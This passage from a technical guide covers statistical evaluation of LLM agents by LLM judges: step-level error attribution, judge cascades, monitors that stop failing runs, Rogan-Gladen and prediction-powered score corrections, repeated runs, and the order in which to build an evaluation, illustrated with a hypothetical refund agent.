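| Read the whole run at once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Read one step at a time | 27.2% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Repeatedly halve the run | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

DeFA maps which steps use information from earlier ones, lists the suspicious steps and follows their effects through the run. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, overlooked a film in it at step 16 and gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA used the links between these steps to trace the error to step 16. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but left the links out of the final decision, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

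The extra accuracy takes about nine model calls per run. That may not be worthwhile for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, because a single call that reads the whole run gets within three steps of the error almost as often. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single call beat DeFA on that measure, 72.8% to 69.0%. The much higher scores on Who&When Pro probably overstate accuracy on ordinary failures, because its errors are planted and planted errors tend to be easier to see.

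Finding the exact step that caused a failure remains hard in long runs. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found it only 17.2% of the time. *FALAT* (2026), which also follows dependencies between steps, found it in 46.0% of runs by automatically designed teams of agents but 29.1% of runs by teams that people designed.

Judges also have more trouble locating early errors. *TrajAudit* (2026) located 54% to 57% of the errors that occurred in the middle of coding runs, but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. An early mistake may exist only in the agent's plan, so the judge often blames a later step where the effect becomes visible. This weakness is serious because decisive errors tend to come early, as Zhao and colleagues found in command-line runs.

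If the refund agent misreads the delivery date at step 3 and issues a forbidden refund at step 10, the judge may well mark step 10 as the cause. The developer should read backwards from the step the judge marks. To check a suspected cause, the developer can correct the date in the saved run and rerun the agent from that point several times. If the agent now refuses the refund, the misread date caused the failure.

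Imprecise diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's output into a system that rewrites an agent's instructions after failures. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, success rates were 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's original diagnoses.

### Smaller judges and fewer steps

Training a small judge can reduce the cost. Wan and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on step verdicts from larger models. Its F1 at finding wrong steps was 38.0, about the same as an older judge design using GPT-5-mini. Their own design reached 45.7 with larger models. They say the small judge costs hundreds of times less than a large commercial model. But it found only a third of the wrong steps, so a run with no flags is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

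A small model can also advise the agent while it works. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a trained critic with 8 billion parameters guided two coding agents, and the agent and critic together cost 3 to 4 cents per task. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, the total was 17 to 27 cents.

Another way is to judge fewer steps. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) found that failures and hard decisions concentrate in a small share of the steps. In the refund suite, a program could select the refund call, the transfer to an employee and the closing message. Judging these three steps per run would take 600 calls instead of 2,400 and, under the same assumptions, lower the chance of a false alarm on a sound run from 46% to 14%. The judge would still need the earlier conversation as context, and it would miss the misread date at step 3 unless the date reappeared in one of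 the selected steps.

Judging a random sample of 240 of the 2,400 steps would show roughly how often the judge flags a step, but any particular bad step has only a 10% chance of being in the sample. Random sampling is therefore useful for watching trends and finding problems that the shop's selection rule misses, but it isn't a reliable way to catch individual bad refunds.

The shop could also send only a cheap judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, as Subramanian did. Li, Miao and colleagues tested this with Jev as the cheap judge and GPT-6 Astra as the stronger one. Jev costs 4.4 cents per 1,000 verdicts and takes a median of 0.15 seconds, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers accepted Jev's verdict when its probability was at least 90% and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra.

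| Test | Sent to GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy with both judges | Accuracy of GPT-6 Astra alone | Share of GPT-6 Astra's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 pairs of answers | 31.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |
| 570 pairs from two new sources | 74.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

The 570 new pairs were judged with stricter thresholds, chosen using 100 labelled examples from each source. The median delay was 1.87 seconds, almost the same as the 1.91 seconds for GPT-6 Astra alone, because most verdicts needed both judges. In a live test on 510 of the easier pairs, the median fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.27, but pairs that needed the second judge still took longer than they would have with the strong judge alone.

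The method saves a lot of time and money only if the cheap judge is confident about most of the work and right when it is confident. Jev did well when the evidence was visible in the text, but badly when it had to work out an answer or when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. It therefore seems likely to be better at checking whether the customer said yes than at deciding whether a long investigation was heading in the right direction. But Li, Miao and colleagues tested single answers and pairs, not agent steps.

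The shop shouldn't expect this to improve accuracy much. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best thresholds after seeing the results, combining two cheap judges gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) found that sending hard cases to a stronger model didn't reliably beat using clear criteria and averaging several verdicts at a similar cost. Writing a better rubric is therefore the more sensible first step.

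Sending only flagged steps to the strong judge is riskier. Suppose 60 of the 2,400 steps are wrong, and the cheap judge catches 90% of them and flags 5% of the sound steps. The strong judge then checks 171 steps, of which 54 are wrong. It can clear some of the 117 false alarms, though fewer if it makes the same mistakes as the cheap judge, but it never receives the six wrong steps that the cheap judge passed.

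### Judging after the run

If the judge works on saved runs, its delay affects only the developers. The shop can start all 200 whole-run calls together and read the results a few minutes later. Diagnosis and partial credit should be done this way, because neither needs an answer before the agent acts.

The shop doesn't need step verdicts for every run either. If 50 of the 200 runs fail, it can ask the judge for the decisive error in each of those 50 and check a sample of the successful runs for broken rules. If it only wants a rough measure of how well the agent worked, one score for the whole trajectory may be enough. In *LiveMCP-101*, Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare each run with a reference run and give separate scores from 1 to 5 for the result and the trajectory.

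### Judging while the agent works

Judging during a run makes sense when the verdict can change what happens next, and it doesn't always have to delay the agent. Wan and colleagues' judge summarises each screenshot while the computer carries out the agent's next action, so only the final assessment is left for the end. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the agent submits claims as it works, and a verifier checks them in the background and returns any counterexample with the agent's next call. On one hard mathematics problem, the verifier refuted the agent's final answer and the agent corrected it. A background check can finish too late to stop an action, but this does little harm if the agent can undo its work.

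Such checks can stop runs that are likely to fail. Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the task and the last eight steps of a coding run. When set so that it mistakenly stopped about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agents. For the agent with the 20.4% saving, a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. That agent solved 66.6% of tasks, so losing 5% of its successes would lower its solve rate by about 3.3 percentage points, while tokens per solved task would fall by about 16%.

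Agents can also predict their own failures. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping a run when the agent judged its task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but reduced success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

A monitor may mainly detect hard tasks, which is less useful than detecting a run that has gone wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. The restart results from Wang, Lyu and colleagues suggest that the concern is justified. When the alarm was set to stop 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting the stopped runs from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. The rate rose to 71.8% when the new run could also look at the code changes from the stopped one, so much of the benefit came from saving partial work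 rather than from abandoning a bad attempt.

Agents can also keep running too long after they succeed. *Termination Lag* (2026) measures when a coding agent's fix first becomes correct, which gives the maximum savings possible from stopping at that point.

None of this would help the refund agent much. The coding monitor worked best when it stayed silent for the first 20 steps, and a refund run has only 12. The shop should also let every run finish when measuring the pass rate, because each wrongly stopped run would count as a failure.

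Irreversible actions are the strongest reason to make an agent wait for a check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on the full plan, checks before each action and checks after the run, and only the first two can prevent harm. *Task-State Governance* (2026) argues that in high-stakes business software an unchecked error does far more harm than the delay. This is plausible, but the paper's user studies did not measure the trade-off in live use, so each team has to estimate it.

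For the refund agent, suppose 2% of attempted refunds lack consent, each of these costs the shop $20 to put right, and a judge catches 90% of them. Checking each refund then saves 36 cents on average. If the judge also blocks 5% of valid refunds, and an employee spends $3 worth of time on each, false alarms cost about 15 cents per refund. After paying for the judge, each check saves about 20 cents and adds a two-second wait. Checking all 12 steps would make the customer wait 24 seconds, mostly for lookups that change nothing.

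The shop should therefore have a program check the identity record, date and amount before each refund, and have the agent wait for a judge only to check consent. That judge then becomes part of the agent, so the evaluation has to run with it switched on. A different grader should check consent afterwards, preferably a person reviewing a sample of runs, because the same judge would probably approve the same bad refunds again.

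## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A judge's errors affect the success rate that the shop reports, even when its error rates are known. The shop can use those error rates to correct for this on average, by estimating the share of runs that truly succeeded from the share the judge passed. The judge in the first example passed 90% of the good refund runs (its sensitivity) and failed 70% of the bad ones (its specificity).

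### Why the pass rate is biased

Let θ be the true success rate, q1 the sensitivity and q0 the specificity. A share θ of the runs are good, and the judge passes q1 of those. The other 1 − θ are bad, and the judge wrongly passes 1 − q0 of those. Its pass rate p is therefore

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

For an agent that succeeds half the time, this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. Grading more runs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the 10-point error, so the shop would still get about 60% with a million runs.

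The bias can go in either direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two kinds of mistake cancel when the true success rate θ equals (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is 75% for this judge. The judge overstates success rates below 75% and understates those above. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time scores 36%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 84%, so a real gap of 80 points shrinks to 48.

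### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the same equation for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the refund agent, it gives a corrected pass rate of (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. If the judge passes 66% of a new version's runs, the corrected rate is 0.36 / 0.60, or 60%. The estimated gain is therefore ten points, compared with six in the judge's uncorrected pass rates.

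The formula can also produce impossible values. A judge with a specificity of 70% should pass about 30% of bad runs, so if it passes only 25% of all runs, the corrected success rate is −8%. This is more likely when few labels are available. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative.

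### The margin of error

The corrected rate is uncertain because the shop has graded a limited number of runs and has estimated the judge's error rates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give a variance that includes both:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here n is the number of runs the judge graded, m0 the number of labelled failures and m1 the number of labelled successes. With n = 200 and m0 = m1 = 100, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.0012, 0.0005 and 0.0002. Their unrounded sum is 0.00195, and dividing by 0.36 gives 0.0054. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of 0.0054, or about 14 points, so the true rate is probably between 36% and 64%.

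Without the correction, the margin would be only 7 points, but the interval would run from 53% to 67% and exclude the true rate of 50%.

The table shows the margin for other numbers of runs and labels, with half the labels on successes and half on failures.

| Labels | 200 runs | 1,000 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±17 | ±14 | ±13 |
| 200 | ±14 | ±10 | ±9 |
| 800 | ±12 | ±7 | ±4 |
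| Unlimited | ±11 | ±5 | 0 |

The shop's margin of error can't fall below about ±9 points with 200 labels, however many runs it grades, or below ±11 with 200 runs, however many labels it buys.

Labels that the shop used to improve the judge shouldn't be used to correct its score. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even adjusting the prompt after looking at disagreements makes the judge seem more accurate on those runs than it is. If the shop labels 200 runs but holds out only 90 for the final test, as in the earlier procedure, the margin with 200 graded runs is about ±17.

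### Dividing the labels between successes and failures

An even split isn't always best. If the agent usually succeeds, most verdicts are on good runs, so the sensitivity affects the result more than the specificity does. The shop also needs more labels for whichever error rate is higher, because higher rates (up to 50%) are harder to pin down. Lee and colleagues combine the two considerations in a rule that holds approximately when the judge is accurate:

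m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1))

For the refund agent at 50%, this gives about 107 failures and 93 successes, which barely changes the margin. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, it gives about 50 failures and 150 successes, which reduces the margin from 8.9 points to 7.5 with unlimited runs.

The shop doesn't know the error rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels. The shop also doesn't know which runs succeeded until someone labels them. It can look for failures among the runs of older versions, but it shouldn't choose runs by the judge's verdict. If people labelled mostly runs that the judge had failed, the sample would contain too many wrong rejections and too few wrong passes.

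### When human labels alone are better

The shop could instead use its 200 labels on random runs of the current agent and report the share that succeeded. At a true success rate of 50%, the margin of error is ±7 points, narrower than the ±9 points from the corrected judge with unlimited runs.

Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge does better. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for an agent that succeeds half the time, and about 93% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between pairs of answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

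A large advantage of the corrected judge is that the shop may be able to reuse its human labels. Without the judge, the shop can't use labels of this month's runs to score next month's agent. With it, if the judge's error rates stay the same from one version of the agent to the next, the shop could label 200 runs once and use those labels to correct every later score.

### Prediction-powered inference

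*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the agent's runs, and the judge grades both that sample and the rest. The estimate is

θ = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs − (judge's pass rate − people's pass rate on the labelled runs)

If the judge passes 60 of 100 labelled runs and people pass 50 of the same runs, the judge overstates success by 10 percentage points. If it also passes 60% of the unlabelled runs, subtracting those 10 points gives a corrected score of 50%.

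PPI and the Rogan-Gladen correction agree here, but they rely on different assumptions. Suppose the shop keeps the old labels and the judge passes 66% of the new version's runs. PPI subtracts the same 10 points and gives 56%, but if the judge's error rates haven't changed, the true rate is 60%. The judge's overstatement shrinks as the agent improves, because there are fewer bad runs to pass by mistake. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows for a changed success rate, which Lee and colleagues cite as an advantage. PPI needs labels from a random sample of the version under test, so the shop can't use a set it has deliberately balanced between successes and failures.

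Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prefer PPI because they prove that, in large samples, its variance is lower than that of the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also recommend a refinement called PPI++, which gives the judge a weight λ:

θ = people's pass rate on the labelled runs + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs − judge's pass rate on the labelled runs)

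The estimator is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and does not use the judge when λ = 0. PPI++ uses the data to estimate the λ that gives the smallest variance. The table applies the published formulas to the refund judge, with 200 labels and a true rate of 50%.

| Method | 200 judged runs | Unlimited judged runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±14.4 | ±8.9 |
| PPI | ±9.1 | ±6.0 |
| PPI++ | ±6.2 | ±5.5 |
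| Human labels alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |

Only PPI++ beats human labels alone in both columns, and only slightly. Arawjo expresses the gain as an effective number of labels, which depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the refund judge, the squared correlation is 0.375, so if the shop labels 50 of its 200 runs, adding the judge makes those labels as informative as about 70 labels without a judge. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and not when it is below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 random labels for each version and treats 15 as the minimum.

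Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena data with 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan-Gladen. The labels alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have added nothing. But the judges were poor. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, and guessing would give 1.

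To score a single version, PPI++ is the better choice if the shop can label a sample of that version's runs. The shop can satisfy PPI++'s main assumption by choosing the sample at random. The alternative assumes that the judge's error rates have stayed the same, which the shop can only hope is true.

### Comparing two versions with one set of labels

The denominator in the Rogan-Gladen formula, q0 + q1 − 1, is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. The refund judge has a J of 0.6. If a judge has the same error rates on two versions, the difference between its pass rates is J times the true difference. The shop can therefore divide the measured six-point gain by 0.6 to estimate a true gain of ten points.

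*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the variance of this estimate. Suppose the judge passes 120 of the old version's runs and 132 of the new version's on the same 200 tasks, and its verdicts on the two versions differ on 60 tasks. The margin on the ten-point gain is about ±13 points, so the gain could be due to chance. If the shop ignored that both versions attempted the same tasks, the margin would be ±16. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using such paired differences whenever possible, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The labels contribute almost nothing to this margin, so the shop would need more tasks to narrow it, about 330 for a margin of ±10.

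The correction depends on the judge having the same error rates on both versions. Suppose the new version writes longer, more confident messages, and the judge's specificity on its runs falls from 70% to 60%. The new version's true success rate is also lower, at 45% instead of 50%. The judge passes 62.5% of the new version's runs, and correcting that figure with the old labels gives 54%. The shop would wrongly conclude that the new version is four points better.

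Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. A judge then read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated difference with Mistral Large as the judge.

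| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared correction treated Gemma's low pass rate as a sign of wrong answers and cut its estimated accuracy to 24%, although its true accuracy was 77%. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal, with a shared estimate of −21.8.

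This was a harsh test. The judges had no answer key, and a model can choose the right letter after poor reasoning, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been fair criticism. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, far below the refund judge's 0.6. Still, the raw verdicts were in the wrong direction, and the correction more than doubled their error.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its margin of error. This check gave a clear warning on the biology questions but not on the maths questions, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate at maths, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

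The check also needs many labels. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures for each version, the shop would know the difference in J only to within about 0.15, which is too imprecise to detect the ten-point fall in specificity in the example above. And once the shop has labels for both versions, it no longer needs to share labels between them. Old labels are therefore reasonable for tracking small changes to the same agent, but not for deciding between agents that write differently.

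For a decision that matters, the shop should choose tasks at random, label both versions' runs on them without showing the labeller which version is which, and then use PPI++ on the paired results. In a constructed example from Arawjo, a student rewrites an application's feedback in a plainer style, which makes it shorter, but the judge favours long answers. On 60 practice sessions, the raw scores show no difference between the two styles. Without needing to know about the judge's bias, the student labels 15 sessions in both styles, and the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.4 points on a 25-point scale, close to the 1.5 built into the data.

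Scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. The judge in that example had an agreement of 0.83 with the student's labels, where 1 is perfect. In one of Arawjo's simulations, comparisons using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 showed a significant difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

### When correction makes the score worse

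Epidemiologists have long known that an estimate adjusted with the Rogan-Gladen correction can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner that showed this. The correction removes bias but divides the random error by J, so when J is low, the added noise can outweigh the bias removed.

In the refund example, with 200 runs and 200 labels, the raw score is typically wrong by about 11 points, mostly because of its ten-point bias, and the corrected score by about 7. If the judge instead had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50% (J = 0.2), it would still pass 60% of the runs of an agent that succeeds half the time, and the raw score would be as wrong as before. But the corrected score would typically be wrong by 24 points. Even with the first judge, the correction does harm if the agent succeeds 75% of the time, because the raw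 score is then unbiased and the correction only adds noise.

This is a good reason not to quote the corrected number alone, but a poor reason to go back to the raw score. The shop can't know that the errors cancel without knowing the true rate. With a J of 0.2, the corrected margin of nearly ±50 points correctly shows how little information the judge's verdicts contain, while the raw score's ±7 hides it. In some of Chen and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, the interval around the raw score missed the true value in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

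PPI++ mostly avoids the dilemma. As J falls, it gives the judge less weight, and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone. With a J of 0.2, the refund example's margin would be ±6.9, the same as without a judge. However, PPI++ still exaggerated Gemma's lead on the biology questions. When J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a more favourable formula.

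In the worst case, J is zero and the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. No correction can recover a success rate from a check that passes everything. This happened partly because the check failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, even though the judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. The team needed to connect the judge's findings to the check before any statistics could help.

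### Repeated runs of one task

The margins so far assume that each run is of a different task. Repeated runs add less information, and how much less depends on the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every task is equally hard and 1 if each task always ends the same way. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to measure how inconsistent agents are between runs. With K runs of each task, the effective number of runs is

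total runs / (1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the same adjustment to questions that share a topic. Suppose the judge's verdicts have an ICC of 0.8, close to the figure that *Continue or Restart?* found for the outcomes of coding runs. If the shop runs its original 40 tasks five times each, the 200 runs carry about as much information as 48 independent runs, and the margin on the corrected score grows from ±14 points to ±25. If it runs all 200 tasks five times each, the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 238 independent runs, and the margin falls only from ±14.4 points to ±13.7.

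Repeated runs help more when the agent is less consistent. In an example by Miller, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 1, which implies an ICC of one third. Running each task twice then cuts the variance of the raw score by a third, and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For the refund suite's corrected score, five runs of each task would reduce the margin to about ±12.

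These figures treat the tasks as a sample of everything customters might ask. If the shop only wants to know which version does better on these same 200 tasks, differences in task difficulty cancel out and repeated runs help much more. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that Bjarnason et al.'s power analysis found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs per task, and a one-point gain about 36. Those agents were graded by unit tests, whereas the refund judge would shrink a two-point gain to 1.2 points, so the shop would probably need more runs.

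Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, doesn't solve the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation at a temperature of zero. One agent's average score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at that setting, so the shop would be measuring a different agent from the one its customers use.

The margin is also too small if the 100 labelled failures come from only 20 tasks, because the formula counts a mistake that the judge repeats on all five runs of a task as five separate mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem among its judged items, which are pairs of reviews of the same scientific papers. It draws whole papers at random with replacement, recalculates the corrected rate, repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The shop can resample whole tasks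 in the same way, for both the judged and the labelled runs.

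## The order in which to build an evaluation

Building all these parts before releasing the agent could take a team months, and some of the graders might never catch anything, so the shop has to decide which parts to build first.

### Two views on where to start

Anthropic's January 2026 guide advises teams to start early. At first, 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small suite can detect. Before release, a team can begin with the checks it already does by hand. After release, it can find failures in its bug tracker and support queue. The guide warns that evaluations get harder to build later, when the team has to work backwards from a live system to decide what counts as success.

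Anthropic also recommends *eval-driven development*, which means writing tasks for a planned ability before the agent has it and then improving the agent until it passes. Writing the tasks is useful even before anyone runs them, because two engineers can read the same specification and not notice that they disagree about an edge case until they have to write down the correct result.

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar generally advise against working this way in their hamel.dev guide. They argue that a language model can fail in too many ways for anyone to predict, so a team should write graders for errors it has found rather than errors it imagines. They start with *error analysis*, in which someone who knows the customers reads runs, notes the first thing that went wrong in each, groups the notes by kind of failure, and counts each kind. The team then fixes whatever a clearer instruction can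 fix, and builds automated graders only for failures that persist and matter. They make an exception for narrow rules where it is clear in advance what counts as success, such as never mentioning a competitor.

In practice the two approaches overlap a good deal. Anthropic's first tasks come from real failures, which someone has to notice before writing the tasks, and its Claude Code team started with quick changes based on user feedback and added evaluations later. Both guides draw on their authors' experience, and neither compares teams that worked in different orders. They disagree mainly about whether a team can settle its criteria before it sees any runs, and how much it loses by building a grader it doesn't need.

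### Writing criteria before seeing any runs

Much of the evidence for reading first comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study that Shankar also led. The researchers watched nine practitioners build graders for a program that used GPT-3.5 to pick out well-known people and things in tweets. A tool suggested criteria, asked the participants to mark outputs as good or bad, and chose the graders that best matched their marks.

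Marking outputs changed the participants' criteria, a change the researchers called *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output containing something that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns.

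Shankar and colleagues studied nine people working on one task for about an hour, which is too little evidence for their general conclusion that criteria can't be settled completely before people judge outputs. Eight of the nine were also pleased with how well the tool's suggestions matched what they wanted, although the tool had worked mostly from the prompt. The participants may have changed the proper-noun rule because they had learned what they needed, or because they had lowered their standard to suit the model. If the refund agent skipped the identity check in a third of its runs, the shop shouldn't conclude that checking most customers is good enough.

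In a later test, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) asked experts, ordinary users and five language models to write criteria for tasks in nutrition and maths teaching, first from the prompt alone and then after seeing an answer. The criteria drifted, though experts often wrote their fact-based criteria as soon as they read the prompt. After seeing the answer, all three groups moved towards criteria about features it contained. The experts and users also reacted to its errors and gaps, but the models didn't, so a model that writes criteria from a flawed answer may build the flaw into the standard.

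After finding criteria in the outputs, evaluators still need to turn them into scoring rules that cover every input, including edge cases and cases where several criteria interact (*Who's Keeping Score?*, 2026).

Most of the refund agent's criteria can be written before anyone reads its runs. The policy sets the 30-day window, the $100 limit and the identity check, and the shop can write programs to test for these on the first day. But nobody is likely to ask whether "whatever, just fix it" counts as consent until a customer writes it. The shop should write its judges' rubrics after reading runs, and let the head of customer service refuse any change that merely excuses what the agent does.

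### What an unused grader costs

Besides labelling, a judge needs weekly maintenance and coordination between developers, product managers and experts, according to hamel.dev. Suppose the head of customer service takes five minutes to label a refund run and spends an hour a week maintaining each judge. Labelling 200 runs for one judge would take about 17 hours, and maintaining it would take 52 hours a year. Four judges would take about 275 hours in the first year, or less if they shared some labels. A program that checks the refund amount might take two hours to write and very little time to maintain.

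Anthropic replies that the effort of evaluation is visible at the start, while the benefits build up later. For example, when a new model comes out, a team with a suite can adopt it in days, while a team without one faces weeks of testing. This is a good argument for having tasks and programs early, but a weaker one for any particular judge, because a judge for a failure that never happens doesn't help compare models. If the shop worries about a failure it hasn't seen, it can follow hamel.dev's advice and try to provoke the failure at least once before building a grader.

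### Nine stages and when to move on

The sequence below combines the two guides with the checks that earlier results support. Nobody has tested it against a different order.

| Stage | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|
| 1. Read runs | Further runs have stopped revealing new kinds of failure |
| 2. Write tasks | Each common or serious failure has a task, and two experts agree on the correct result |
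| 3. Check references | A person can carry out each reference solution with the agent's tools, and the policy allows it |
| 4. Add program graders | Programs pass the reference solutions and fail bad agents, but important failures still get through |
| 5. Label runs | Two people's blind labels agree well, and there are enough passes and failures to test a judge |
| 6. Build and test a judge | Its error rates on held-out labels are low enough for the decision the team has to make |
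| 7. Correct the score | The margin of error is smaller than the differences the team needs to detect |
| 8. Add step grading, if reading failed runs doesn't reveal the causes | The step verdicts lead developers to causes they can confirm |
| 9. Sample live runs | None; the team continues until a change sends it back |

Many teams can go straight from stage 4 to stage 9. If programs detect every failure that matters, a team doesn't need to label 200 runs or build a judge.

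### From the first runs to 200 tasks

The shop begins by having the agent answer 100 past refund requests in a copy of the database. The head of customer service then reads all 100. The guidance on hamel.dev allows a model to search the rest for similar failures after a person has read the first 30 or so, but the shop doesn't do this because a model that looks for known failures may miss new ones.

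The number of runs determines which failures the shop is likely to see. A failure that occurs in 10% of runs has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 runs. A failure that occurs in 3% of runs has a similar chance of appearing in about 100 runs. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs still has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. The shop therefore writes tasks for rare but serious failures directly from its policy.

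In this example, 38 of the 100 runs contain a failure.

| First failure in the run | Runs | Found by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Customer didn't agree to the stated amount | 11 | 3 |
| Agent miscounted the 30 days | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong refund amount | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong reason for a refusal | 5 | 0 |
| Request over $100 not passed to an employee | 4 | 4 |
| Reply much too long | 3 | 3 |

Counting only the first failure in each run saves time, but it understates problems that come late in a conversation, such as missing consent. The counts can also be too low for any kind of failure the reader recognised only after reading most of the runs. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) read 900 runs by hand, one model after another, and went back to check the earlier models when a pattern appeared in a later one. The shop should reread its early runs for the same reason.

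Programs can find 25 of the 38 failures. Before building anything for the other 13, the shop adds a length limit and a list of valid refusal reasons to the agent's instructions. In 100 new runs, the long replies disappear and wrong reasons fall from five to one, but the agent still issues nine refunds without proper consent. The shop therefore builds its first judge to check consent, and an employee reads the refusals until there is a judge for those too.

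The fresh runs matter because instructions written to fix particular conversations may work only on those conversations. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds benchmarks from real use, takes the same precaution on a larger scale. It set aside 10,000 sessions from each of two kinds of agent for discovering bad behaviour, and kept those sessions out of the benchmark.

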